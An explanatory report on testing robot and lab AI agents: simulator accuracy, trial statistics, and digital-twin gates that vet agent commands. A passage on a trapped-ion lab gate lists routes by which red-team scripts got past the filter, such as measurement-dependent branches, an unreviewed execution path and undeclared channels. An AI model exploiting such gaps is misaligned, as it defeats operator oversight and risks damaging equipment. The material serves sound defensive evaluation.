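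Part of the gap came from a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in simulation, so it was easier to knock out of place. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger simulated objects to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size. The real tests used surroundings that the policies had never seen in training, while the simulated tests used a familiar setting. The overestimate therefore reflects the change of surroundings as well as the simulator's physics.

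In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) found that simulation tended to underestimate real success. They reconstructed a workspace with Gaussian splatting and tested three policies on two tasks. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in five of the six comparisons and equal in the sixth. With only 15 trials for each policy and task, each gap amounts to one or two trials, although all five are in the same direction.

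The largest underestimates come from Ranawaka and colleagues, whose system builds a simulated scene automatically from a video. On a dish-stacking task, a policy called π0 and the newer π0.5 both succeeded in every real trial, but in only 34% and 64% of simulated trials, respectively. MMRV for the task was still zero because the two policies performed equally well in reality, so there was no real ranking for the simulator to get wrong.

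Much of this disagreement may arise because policies tend to do better in the setting they learned in, whether real or simulated. In another of Ranawaka and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close it. A version of π0.5 that learned from real demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time in reality and 20% in simulation. Those rates were reversed for a version that learned from simulated demonstrations. Hickok's policies learned the tasks in simulation and Sato and colleagues' policies learned from real demonstrations, so their opposite errors fit this pattern. On a table-clearing task, however, Ranawaka and colleagues' simulator overestimated the success of three of five policies that had not been trained in it.

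An operator can't correct for errors like these by subtracting a standard margin. Hickok recommends treating a simulated success rate as an upper bound on the real one. That is sensible for the policies in *SO-101 Bench* but would be badly wrong for the dish-stacking policy that never failed in reality.

### Choosing between policies

A tested simulator is most useful for choosing between policies. A laboratory with six candidate policies for carrying the plate can discard the weakest four in simulation and run real trials only on the best two.

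Simulated tests predict real performance best when the policies being compared learned in similar ways. On the drawer task, Ranawaka and colleagues compared three policies that had learned from real demonstrations, and found a correlation of 0.915 and an MMRV of zero. Their results for six versions of π0 and π0.5, which learned from simulated demonstrations, real ones or both, give a correlation of only about 0.31 and an MMRV of about 0.43. For both models, the version with simulated training scored higher in the simulator, but the version with real training scored at least 40 points higher on the real robot, so a laboratory that used this simulator to choose its training data would have chosen the worse kind.

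Simulated scores also stop being useful for comparing policies once all the policies score well. Ranawaka and colleagues trained four policies for a two-armed robot to throw away trash, each with a different variety of simulated objects. All four scored 97% or 98% in simulation, but on the real robot they scored 0%, 9%, 45% and 28%.

None of this supports a claim about an absolute success rate. If the laboratory requires 95% of plates to arrive safely, a simulated score of 97% doesn't show that a policy meets the requirement. The next section covers ways to correct simulated scores with a few real trials.

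### How much a high correlation proves

The correlations in these studies rest on few policies. A simulator that ranked policies at random would order three correctly one time in six and five correctly one time in 120, so chance is unlikely to explain Hickok's perfect ranking. But a small change in the real results would have broken that ranking. MolmoAct2 came last with seven real successes and the policy above it had eight, so two more successes for MolmoAct2 would have reversed them. Hickok reports a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.169 for MMRV. At the upper end of that range, the simulator would be misordering policies whose real performance differs substantially.

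A high correlation between simulated and real results is easier to get when the policies vary widely in ability. Sato and colleagues trained a third policy from scratch specifically to cover a wider range of performance, and Li and colleagues included a version of one policy from the beginning of its training. This is reasonable, because testing whether a simulator detects differences requires policies that differ noticeably. But any reasonable simulator can distinguish a trained policy from an untrained one, and developers more often have to choose between two versions of similar quality.

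These studies also used tasks that suit the simulators. Li and colleagues chose mostly rigid objects because physics engines can approximate them reasonably well. Sato and colleagues assumed a static workspace with rigid objects. Hickok's simulated objects were all rigid, and a person operating the arm remotely had checked that it could grasp each one. Pouring a solvent or peeling a seal off a sample plate would be a harder test of a simulator.

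Li and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real performance for SIMPLER, across three tasks on one of its two robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested SIMPLER alongside two other simulators, using five newer policies, nine tabletop tasks and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed the lighting, layout, wording or objects and averaged the correlations across these four kinds of change. SIMPLER averaged 0.40, compared with 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. SIMPLER's average covers only the first three kinds because it had no test with new objects.

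The averages hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the visual conditions changed. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change. The real tests also used a different robot set-up from the ones Li and colleagues had modelled. The result shows that a good correlation on one set of policies, tasks and hardware may not hold on another, but it doesn't refute the original SIMPLER figures.

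Ranawaka and colleagues also got poor results from PolaRiS, an earlier system for rebuilding scenes as simulations. Its average correlation was more than 0.59 below that of their own simulator. The correlation was negative on one task, putting a cup in a bowl, and undefined on another, where every policy scored zero in simulation. The PolaRiS designers advise training each policy briefly in the simulator first, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to test the policies unchanged. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how PolaRiS performs when used as intended.

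### Why developers still use simulation

Researchers who build these simulators mostly don't claim to predict success rates. Li and colleagues write that a simulator will always be an imperfect stand-in for reality, and that they want to give developers a quick signal about which changes help. A fair test of SIMPLER is therefore to compare it with other quick signals, such as how closely a policy's commands match those in recorded demonstrations. For the same six policies, that measure had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success, compared with 0.92 for SIMPLER.

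Simulation can also reveal a weakness before anyone sees it on a real robot. Li and colleagues found that one policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with colours closer to the real arm's. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's. This is better evidence than a correlation across policies of very different ability, because the simulator predicted the effect of a change not yet tried on the real arm.

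Some evidence also supports the advice to train policies in the simulator. A policy may fail in simulation because the images look unfamiliar, and such a failure is weak evidence of its ability on a real robot. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, a small amount of training in REALM raised its average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and halved its MMRV. Too much training had the opposite effect, because the policies learned fixed movements that hid how well they would cope with new conditions. Anyone using this method has to choose how much training to give and check that choice with real trials.

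Ranawaka and colleagues improved the agreement between simulated and real results on three long tasks by starting the simulated trials with the first steps already done, for example with the drawer open. The average correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The simulated trials then covered only part of each task, while the real trials covered all of it. This is reasonable for ranking policies, but the simulated score no longer estimates success on the full task.

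These replies are convincing for a developer who wants to improve a policy and will test the best version on a real robot anyway, but they don't help an operator who wants to know whether the robot is safe to leave alone with an expensive instrument.

### Rare damage

A success rate doesn't measure damage. A robot that puts a plate in the wrong place and a robot that drives its gripper into an instrument both score zero for the trial, although only the second failure requires an engineer to make repairs. A simulator could therefore rank policies perfectly by success without showing which is more likely to break something.

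These studies include too few real trials to validate a simulator's estimate of rare damage. A policy that bends a needle once in a thousand runs will almost certainly bend none in 15 or 45 real trials. A million simulated runs can estimate the rate precisely, but the estimate is reliable only if the simulator correctly models what makes the needle bend.

Some errors in these simulators affect the kind of contact that causes damage. In Hickok's tests, the best agent failed 16 times on the real arm. It knocked the bin in five of those failures and moved an object it should have left alone in three, so half of its failures would have been collisions or disturbances on a laboratory bench. The simulated bin was too heavy, which made knocking it look less likely than it was.

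In Sato and colleagues' simulation, only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface were solid. Everything else was an image. This works well for generating realistic camera views and was enough for their tasks. But if a laboratory used the same method, the arm could pass through the image of a mass spectrometer without the simulator registering a collision. A digital twin that checks individual commands before execution, which a later section covers, needs a solid model of everything the arm could hit.

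## Drawing sound conclusions from few real trials

Suppose the laboratory tests two policies for carrying the sample plate, running each 20 times on the real arm. The old policy succeeds 12 times and the new one 14 times, which is weak evidence that the new one is better. If both policies truly succeeded 65% of the time, their success counts would still differ by two or more in about six out of ten such tests.

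A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a measured rate. A method for computing 95% intervals should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For s successes in n trials, with p̂ = s/n and z = 1.96, the widely used Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is 39% to 78%. For 14 successes, the interval is 48% to 85%. According to *Physical AI*, telling a true rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy, allowing a 5% chance of detecting a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing the real difference.

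Twenty trials can be enough to confirm a large difference. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of mobile robots, compared two ways of commanding a robot's joints at three stages of training. One succeeded 8, 8 and 7 times out of 20, and the other 1, 0 and 0 times. Exact tests comparing the two on their shared starting scenes confirmed the difference at all three stages.

*SuperSuit* reports only the best of the three stages in its main results, and acknowledges that this biases the rates upwards. If three versions of a policy each have a true success rate of 60% and each is tested in 20 trials, the highest of the three measured rates will average about 69%. A developer who reports the best of three versions of a new policy, but tests only one version of the old one, can therefore get about 14 successes against about 12 even when the policies are equally good.

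### Common practice in robotics

Many published comparisons of robot policies are this small or smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers, which usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 did not report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15. Even with 20 trials per method, a standard test can't distinguish success rates that are 20 percentage points apart.

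Ten trials per task is more defensible when a study covers many tasks. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the margin for ten trials at about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Ten trials on each of 20 tasks would cut the margin for the average to about seven points, but the estimate for any single task would remain imprecise. *RoboLab* advises at least 100 trials per task to distinguish policies whose success rates differ by less than ten points, which is still well short of the 356 needed to distinguish 60% from 70%.

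The best count of unsupported claims comes from simulated benchmarks, where running more trials would be easy. Papers usually publish only an average score, so Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, worked out which claims of a new record would be statistically significant whatever individual results produced the averages. The share that passed was 19.8% on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv (the benchmark version of SIMPLER), 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other claims may still be true, and many might pass if the papers published the result of each trial.

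In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, 1,800 in all, without telling the operators which policy was running. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. At that rate, even 50 trials leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

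### Fifty trials without a failure

An operator worried about damage needs a different calculation. Suppose the arm has carried 50 plates without hitting the instrument. If it hits the instrument in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

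The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 50 clean runs, the operator can't rule out that the arm hits the instrument as often as once in every 17 runs. Showing that the collision rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 100 days at 30 plates a day. If there is one collision during testing, the total needed rises to about 4,700 runs. Driverless cars need so many test miles for the same reason.

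This limit on the rate of bent needles is based only on the trials. An engineer who knows that the motors can't push hard enough to bend the needle has good reason to expect a much lower rate. But that confidence comes from knowing the motors' maximum force, and 50 runs without a bent needle add little to it.

### Trials that share a cause

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions the arm will work in. Suppose the gripper misses the plate only when the plate holder sits three millimetres too far left. If a technician bolts the holder down once and then runs 50 trials, all 50 will succeed or all 50 will fail. *Physical AI* warns that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can link trial results in this way.

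Suppose the technician instead runs ten trials on each of five days, setting up the holder afresh each morning. If the set-up entirely decides the outcome, the laboratory has five independent results instead of 50, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. Usually the set-up matters only partly. With m trials a day and a correlation ρ between results on the same day, n trials tell the tester about as much about the average success rate as

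n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the 50 trials are worth about 14.

Arkhangelskiy found that moving the camera and the bins from the same side to opposite sides changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between that policy and its closest rival. If evaluators test one policy on Monday and another on Tuesday, a difference in the results could therefore come from a change in the set-up. Arkhangelskiy recommends running the policies in random order in the same session, on the same equipment, with an operator who doesn't know which is which.

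Deliberately testing two policies under the same conditions can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them. If both policies attempt the same starting layouts, the tester can compare them layout by layout, so a hard layout doesn't count against only one of them. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 such pairs of trials are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate, assuming the policies get different results in 30% of layouts. With separate layouts and success rates around 50%, detecting the same difference would take about 97 trials of each policy.

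### Stopping early

An ordinary statistical test produces too many false discoveries when evaluators try to save on expensive real trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead. Each check is another chance for noise to look like a difference. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% error rate, give an overall error rate of about 14%.

A sequential test lets evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for trials that either succeed or fail. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate in advance. After each pair of trials, the evaluator stops if the test shows which policy is better and otherwise runs another pair, up to the maximum. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier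 sequential tests.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1. Their test works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with a stake of X = 1. After each pair of trials, with a score of r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, the stake changes to

X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here ξ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If X reaches 20, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

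With ξ fixed at 0.5, the stake is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds in a pair, halved if only the old one does, and left unchanged if they tie. Eight straight wins for the new policy would raise the stake from 1 to about 26 and end the test.

The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% error rate, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets lose money or break even on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. Because this limit covers every point in the test, the evaluator can check the stake after each pair without raising the error rate.

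To measure the savings, Snyder and colleagues replayed results from the Toyota study. Its five real tasks had 50 trials for each of two policies, or 500 trials in all. Using only success or failure, STEP would have needed 376 trials, 25% fewer. It reached a decision on two tasks and used all the trials on the other three.

If the laboratory stops early, after 15 trials of each policy, it may know which policy is better but will have only a rough idea of how often that policy succeeds.

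### Scoring progress instead of success

A policy that carries the plate to the instrument but just misses the tray has done better than one that never moves, yet both count as failures under pass/fail scoring. A graded score captures the difference. The Toyota researchers, for example, divided their longer tasks into steps and recorded how many the robot completed.

Graded scores also tend to be less noisy. If a score x lies between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x. *SHAPE* (2026), another robotics study, uses this to show that a score with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of a success-or-failure score with the same mean. For example, if a policy succeeds 60% of the time, its success-or-failure score has a variance of 0.24. A graded score that is 0.4 in half the trials and 0.8 in the rest also averages 0.6, but its variance is only 0.04, so the tester needs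 only a sixth as many trials to estimate the mean equally precisely.

On the five real Toyota tasks, using graded scores reduced the number of trials from 500 to 286 with Snyder and colleagues' new test, and to 260 with an older betting method. In simulation, graded scores reduced the number from 2,000 to 598, compared with 1,280 for STEP.

Snyder and colleagues found a larger reduction in trials for one pair of policies on RoboArena, the leaderboard of real robot tests. Establishing a difference took about 80 trials when they were scored as success or failure, but only 18 with graded scores. The graded scores were less noisy, and the policies were also further apart on the graded scale, by more than 30 points compared with about 20 in success rate. Across four RoboArena policies, graded scores separated every pair in 1,419 trials, whereas STEP used 1,979 and left one pair undecided. Both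 sets of scores came from the same robot runs, so grading them added almost no work.

But a policy that makes more progress on a task doesn't always complete it more often. On two of the Toyota tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, the graded test detected a difference between policies within 50 trials and the success-or-failure tests did not. That difference shows only that one policy gets further on average, so a laboratory that can only use delivered plates still needs to measure how many are delivered.

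Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by recording how long the robot takes. With 25 trials per object for each policy, a test comparing the full spread of times could usually distinguish two policies, GR00T and ACT. Comparing the share of items placed within 30 seconds was not reliable enough even with 30 trials. But the test on times only detects a difference and doesn't show which policy is better. Three different policies ranked first under four reasonable ways of summarizing the same data. For instance, ACT was the most likely to beat a human's time on an item but came third on average speed once failures were counted. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

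### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated success rates can be badly wrong even when the simulator ranks policies well, as the previous section showed, but a few real trials can correct them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to robots. This statistical method combines many predictions with a few reliable measurements.

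The tester draws n test layouts at random and runs the policy in each of them twice, once on the real robot and once in simulation. The tester then runs N more layouts in simulation only. If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the estimate of real performance is

μ̂ = (average f over the N extra layouts) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

Suppose the policy succeeds in 74% of 50 layouts in simulation and 64% of the same layouts on the real arm, so the correction is −10 points. If it succeeds in 76% of 2,000 extra simulated layouts, the estimated real-world success rate is 66%. If the simulator is always too optimistic by the same amount, the correction removes the error.

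The precision of the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual layouts:

Var(μ̂) = σ_f²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n

Here σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them across layouts. With unlimited simulation the first term disappears. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time in both settings, each variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With a correlation of 0.8, the bracket comes to 0.21 + 0.21 − 0.336 = 0.084. The 95% margins with 50 real trials are then:

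- Real trials alone: 1.96 × √(0.21/50), or about 13 points.
- Real trials paired with simulation: 1.96 × √(0.084/50), or about 8 points.

It would take 125 real trials without simulation to reach the same eight-point margin.

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to achieve. This correlation measures agreement across layouts for a single policy, whereas the correlations in the previous section compared average scores across policies. In this example, 0.8 means the simulated and real attempts have the same outcome in about 92% of layouts. In Hickok's tests, agreement ranged from 56% to 91% depending on the policy.

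The method does not help if the real-minus-simulated differences vary as much as the real scores do. When the real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5 for simulation to help. At a correlation of zero, adding simulation doubles the variance.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation was about 0.7, and using 60 paired trials with 700 extra simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth. These reductions are smaller than expected from the variance formula, probably because the researchers used conservative intervals that remain valid for small samples.

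When they dropped the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the method saved nothing. The policy's average real score was then 0.98 out of 1, which left hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. The method may therefore be of little help to an operator who wants to confirm that an already reliable agent is reliable enough.

The extra simulated layouts also have to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues didn't have enough matching objects, so they took the extra ones from a separate library of 3D models. For the second policy, with all the starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The formula would therefore estimate a real score of about 0.78, although the measured average was 0.825. If the library's objects are harder, the estimate is too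 low, and running more simulations won't correct it.

The method also can't rule out rare failures that the simulator doesn't model. Even after 50 pairs without a failure, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 5.8%.

### Sharing and automating real trials

Laboratories can also collect more real trials by sharing the work. RoboArena has run hundreds of double-blind comparisons across seven institutions, according to Abuelsamen. Evaluators run the policies one after another in each scene. Because the scenes come from many rooms and operators, a quirk of one set-up is less likely to determine the result. But RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy, so readers can't judge which differences in its ranking are real.

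AutoEval automates trials on a single robot. One trained model scores each attempt, and another resets the scene. Abuelsamen reports that it completed about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions, after one to three hours of setup. It can score only success or failure. If all 850 trials were independent and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.35%, but independence is doubtful when every trial is run on the same robot, in the same place, within a day.

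Automation also depends on the robot being able to undo its own failures, so a person still has to step in after any failure that does lasting damage.

### What progress scores hide about harm

Badithela and colleagues' scoring scale gives 0 if the robot never grasps the object, 0.25 if the object slips, 0.5 for a successful grasp, 0.75 if the robot then fails to release the object over the target, and 1 for full success. The scale does not account for harm. If the laboratory used it for sample plates, an arm that carried a plate to the instrument and then jammed it into the needle could score 0.75, while an arm that stayed still would score 0. Comparing policies by these scores could therefore favor the more dangerous one, and graded scoring would help produce that result in fewer trials.

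Arkhangelskiy's measure counts dropped items and emergency stops alike, as tasks that the robot never finishes. Separate figures are more informative, because a dropped towel may not matter much in a warehouse, while an emergency stop can mean that a person prevented a collision. Operators had to stop one policy, SmolVLA, for safety in 18.6% of its runs, compared with 2.0% for ACT, whose hard failures were more often dropped items.

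Subtracting points for harm works badly with the betting test. If a collision loses ten points and a perfect run earns one, the evaluator has to rescale an 11-point range to fit between 0 and 1. Ordinary differences in progress shrink to an eleventh of their size, and the test needs many more trials to detect them.

Counting collisions, spills and emergency stops separately and giving each count its own upper limit is simpler. The evaluator then has to decide how many trials each question needs. Eighteen graded trials may be enough to show which policy makes more progress, but a policy with no collisions in 18 trials could still have a collision rate of up to 15%.

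## Checking each command on a digital twin before execution

Few laboratories can run enough real trials to show that collisions are rare, but an operator can check every command before the equipment carries it out. Software runs the command on a digital twin and blocks it if the twin predicts harm. This safeguard works only for harms that the twin models.

Some gates check commands without a digital twin. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and laboratory instruments. It checks that each command has a known name, the required inputs and values within an allowed range, and it runs only code that engineers have reviewed. In the chemical screen, it would block a 20-microlitre injection if engineers had capped injections at 5 microlitres. It would not stop the arm from hitting an open drawer on its way to a permitted position, because the command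 itself would pass these checks. Ren and colleagues plan to add a simulator and state that PUDA doesn't guarantee that every possible command is safe.

### The loop, step by step

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, divides each operation into phases. With one addition, they would work like this for the arm that carries the sample plate:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as moving the plate to the instrument's tray at a given speed. The software logs the request.
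2. The software reserves the arm and the tray so that no other program can use them. It then reads the sensors and sets the twin to the current state.
3. The twin runs the whole movement, because the arm could hit the drawer halfway even if its final position is safe.
4. A program compares the predicted movement with fixed limits on force, speed and distance from other equipment.
5. If the movement passes, the software grants permission for that exact command. An agent that changes the speed needs new permission.
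6. The arm moves, and the software stops it if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.
7. The sensors confirm where the plate ended up, and the software updates the twin with the measured position.

The fifth step is the addition, and it comes from the trapped-ion system described below.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the loop with an agent that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The twin predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, which the reactor can't handle, so the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the twin predicts no problem. The paper supports its framework by citing existing systems like this one and does not measure how often the check catches harmful commands.

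### A gate for a trapped-ion laboratory

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a safety gate for a physics laboratory at Duke University and then attacked the gate. The laboratory holds single ions (charged atoms) in a vacuum with electric fields and controls them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the control scripts from scratch. It had no direct connection to the equipment, and every request had to pass through a filter.

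The filter first scans a script for forbidden code, such as commands that reach the host computer's operating system. A simulator called dax.sim then runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the devices, and records every hardware operation. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for that device, and blocks the script if any value exceeds its limit. No language model takes part in the decision, so the agent can't get a script approved by arguing for it.

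If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a single-use authorization token that works only for a request with exactly the contents it checked, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless script and run a different one. The filter also stores a hash of each approved script (a short fingerprint of its exact contents) so that it can authorize an identical script later without simulating it again. The weakness of this is that if the operator tightens a limit, scripts approved under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels their stored approvals.

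Sensitive actions need a token from a human operator. Switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, for example, loses all the ions. The operator also has to authorize the use of any instrument that dax.sim doesn't simulate, such as the waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil. These tokens can allow repeated use, and the operator can revoke them. The agent can't use two of the most hazardous devices at all. The filter refuses any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

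On the live equipment at Duke, the agent built five calibration routines for a calcium ion trapped beside a molecular one. It needed an operator's advice on only one, a cooling routine that it later shortened from about 80 milliseconds to 19. With repeated advice from the operator, it also cancelled magnetic interference from the mains supply. The ion then stayed coherent for about 1,480 microseconds, whereas without the cancellation its signal first collapsed after about 180. The researchers also ran the same software on live control hardware in a second laboratory, at the University of Maryland, but without signals from any ions.

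These live runs show that an agent can do useful work behind the gate, but they don't measure how many harmful commands the gate stops. To measure this, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,932 test scripts, many of them designed to get past the filter, and ran about 250 other tests, mostly of how it handles tokens. The filter rejected every ordinary command that would have pushed a declared device past its limit, even when a script raised the value gradually in a loop. It also approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. By the calculation in the previous section, the false rejection rate is therefore at most about 0.5%, provided that future scripts resemble these.

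Some of the other scripts got through:

- The simulated light detector always reads zero, so the simulation follows only one path through a script that reacts to a measurement. Such a script could stay within its limits when the ion is dark and exceed them when it glows. The first scan catches obvious cases but misses indirect ones.
- The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, so some real outputs can differ from the simulated ones.
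- A separate tool can run a file that the agent has written before the filter reviews it. The researchers left this path open for now so as not to slow the agent down.
- The filter is meant to send a script to a person if it uses a device with no declared limits. But the researchers' list of what passes includes channels that the operator never declared.
- The filter checks only what the current script commands, not settings left over from an earlier one.

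Because it doesn't track settings left over from earlier scripts, dax.sim is closer to a simulator than to a digital twin in the strict sense. Suppose one script leaves a laser channel on and the next switches on a second channel that feeds the same beam. Each script could be within its limits while the combined power damages a lens.

Wang and colleagues treat undeclared devices and leftover settings as the operator's responsibility, not as flaws in the filter. That is fair when judging the software, but a laboratory estimating how much damage to expect should count the resulting accidents as misses, because the lens is ruined whoever is responsible.

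The filter also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense, so a script can stay within every limit and still produce meaningless data. Catching that requires tests of experimental results, such as Google's VERID, which the next section covers.

### When agents build the twin

At Duke, the simulator already existed and people set the limits. In *Self-Building Labs*, agents running on GPT-6 Astra build the twin themselves from photographs, equipment model numbers and the instruments' software interfaces. They look for existing 3D models of the instruments and build approximate ones where none exist. A camera on the robot's wrist then photographs the laboratory from several positions, and the agents move the simulated equipment until the twin's images match the photographs. Software continually checks the instruments' status and updates the twin.

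The agent used this system to make quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, on a real 96-well plate. It wrote the pipetting instructions and tested them in the pipetting robot's simulator. It then recorded the file's hash so that the control software would reject any later change. The robot then carried out all 236 commands. An arm moved the plate between instruments along paths planned in the twin, using cameras and force sensors for the final placement. Work on coordinating several workstations took place only in simulation.

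The plan and the check can share a mistake. If the agent models an instrument as two centimetres too narrow, the agent may plan a path through the real casing, and the twin will show that the path is clear. The program that moves the arm checks the joints' positions and speeds but not collisions, so the next protection is a force sensor that stops the arm only after it has touched something.

The published test of that protection is also only a simulation. After one second of contact, the force was 7.0 newtons with the automatic stop and 20.1 newtons without it. These figures follow from assuming that the arm advances one millimetre per second against an object that pushes back with 20 newtons per millimetre. At ten times that speed, the arm would travel two millimetres during the 0.2 seconds it takes to stop, so the force would exceed 40 newtons.

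Real trials exposed problems that the twin had missed. The agent planned to pull open an instrument's drawer with magnets, but they came loose before the drawer was fully open, so it switched to hooking a finger behind the front panel. Cameras couldn't show how far a needle could safely descend into a vial, so an operator had to help establish the depth. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so a twin that relied on their reports would record steps that never happened.

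A twin built by an agent therefore needs checking against measurements that the agent didn't use to build it. *Self-Building Labs* does this for one part of its twin, a model of liquid moving through tubes. The agent calibrated the model on 16 passages of liquid and then predicted 12 more without adjusting it. Each passage took between five and ten minutes, and every prediction was within 1.4 seconds of the measured time. This is good evidence that the model predicts timing accurately for that solvent in those tubes, but it doesn't show whether the twin predicts collisions correctly. To check that, a person could measure some clearances by hand, especially around surfaces that the cameras can't see.

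People should also set the most important limits themselves. In *Self-Building Labs*, a safety agent uses the twin to look for hazards and propose limits, so it could overlook a hazard for the same reason the planning agent did.

### The same method on a power grid

An agent that helps to run a power grid might propose opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting some customers' supply. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a gate for these actions entirely in simulation. Its release rule is

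G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f̂ is the twin's prediction and S is the set of safe states. The gate releases the action only if G = 1. In a safe state, the network stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and supply cuts stay within a set limit. The rule guarantees a safe state only if the twin's predictions are right and no command can bypass the gate.

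The test used a standard model network with 14 connection points and invented line ratings (the maximum power each line can carry). A random process, rather than a language model, proposed the actions and was set to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time. It made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 simulated attacks. The gate blocked all of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. But the gate could hardly have failed, because the same model was used to label actions as unsafe and to block them. Rafy acknowledges that the result shows only that the software follows its own rule.

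A second experiment is more informative because it gave the twin wrong information. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate released.

| Size of the error | Customer demand misjudged, in either direction | Real line ratings lower than the twin's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low. Errors in the ratings are more serious because every line can carry less than the twin assumes.

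The gate blocked no safe actions in either experiment. When the twin overestimated the line ratings, the gate couldn't have blocked any, because an action that respects the lower real limits also respects the twin's higher ones. Adding a safety margin could protect against overestimated ratings, but it would also block some harmless actions. The experiments left out voltage limits, sudden disturbances, sequences of actions and outdated information about which lines are in service.

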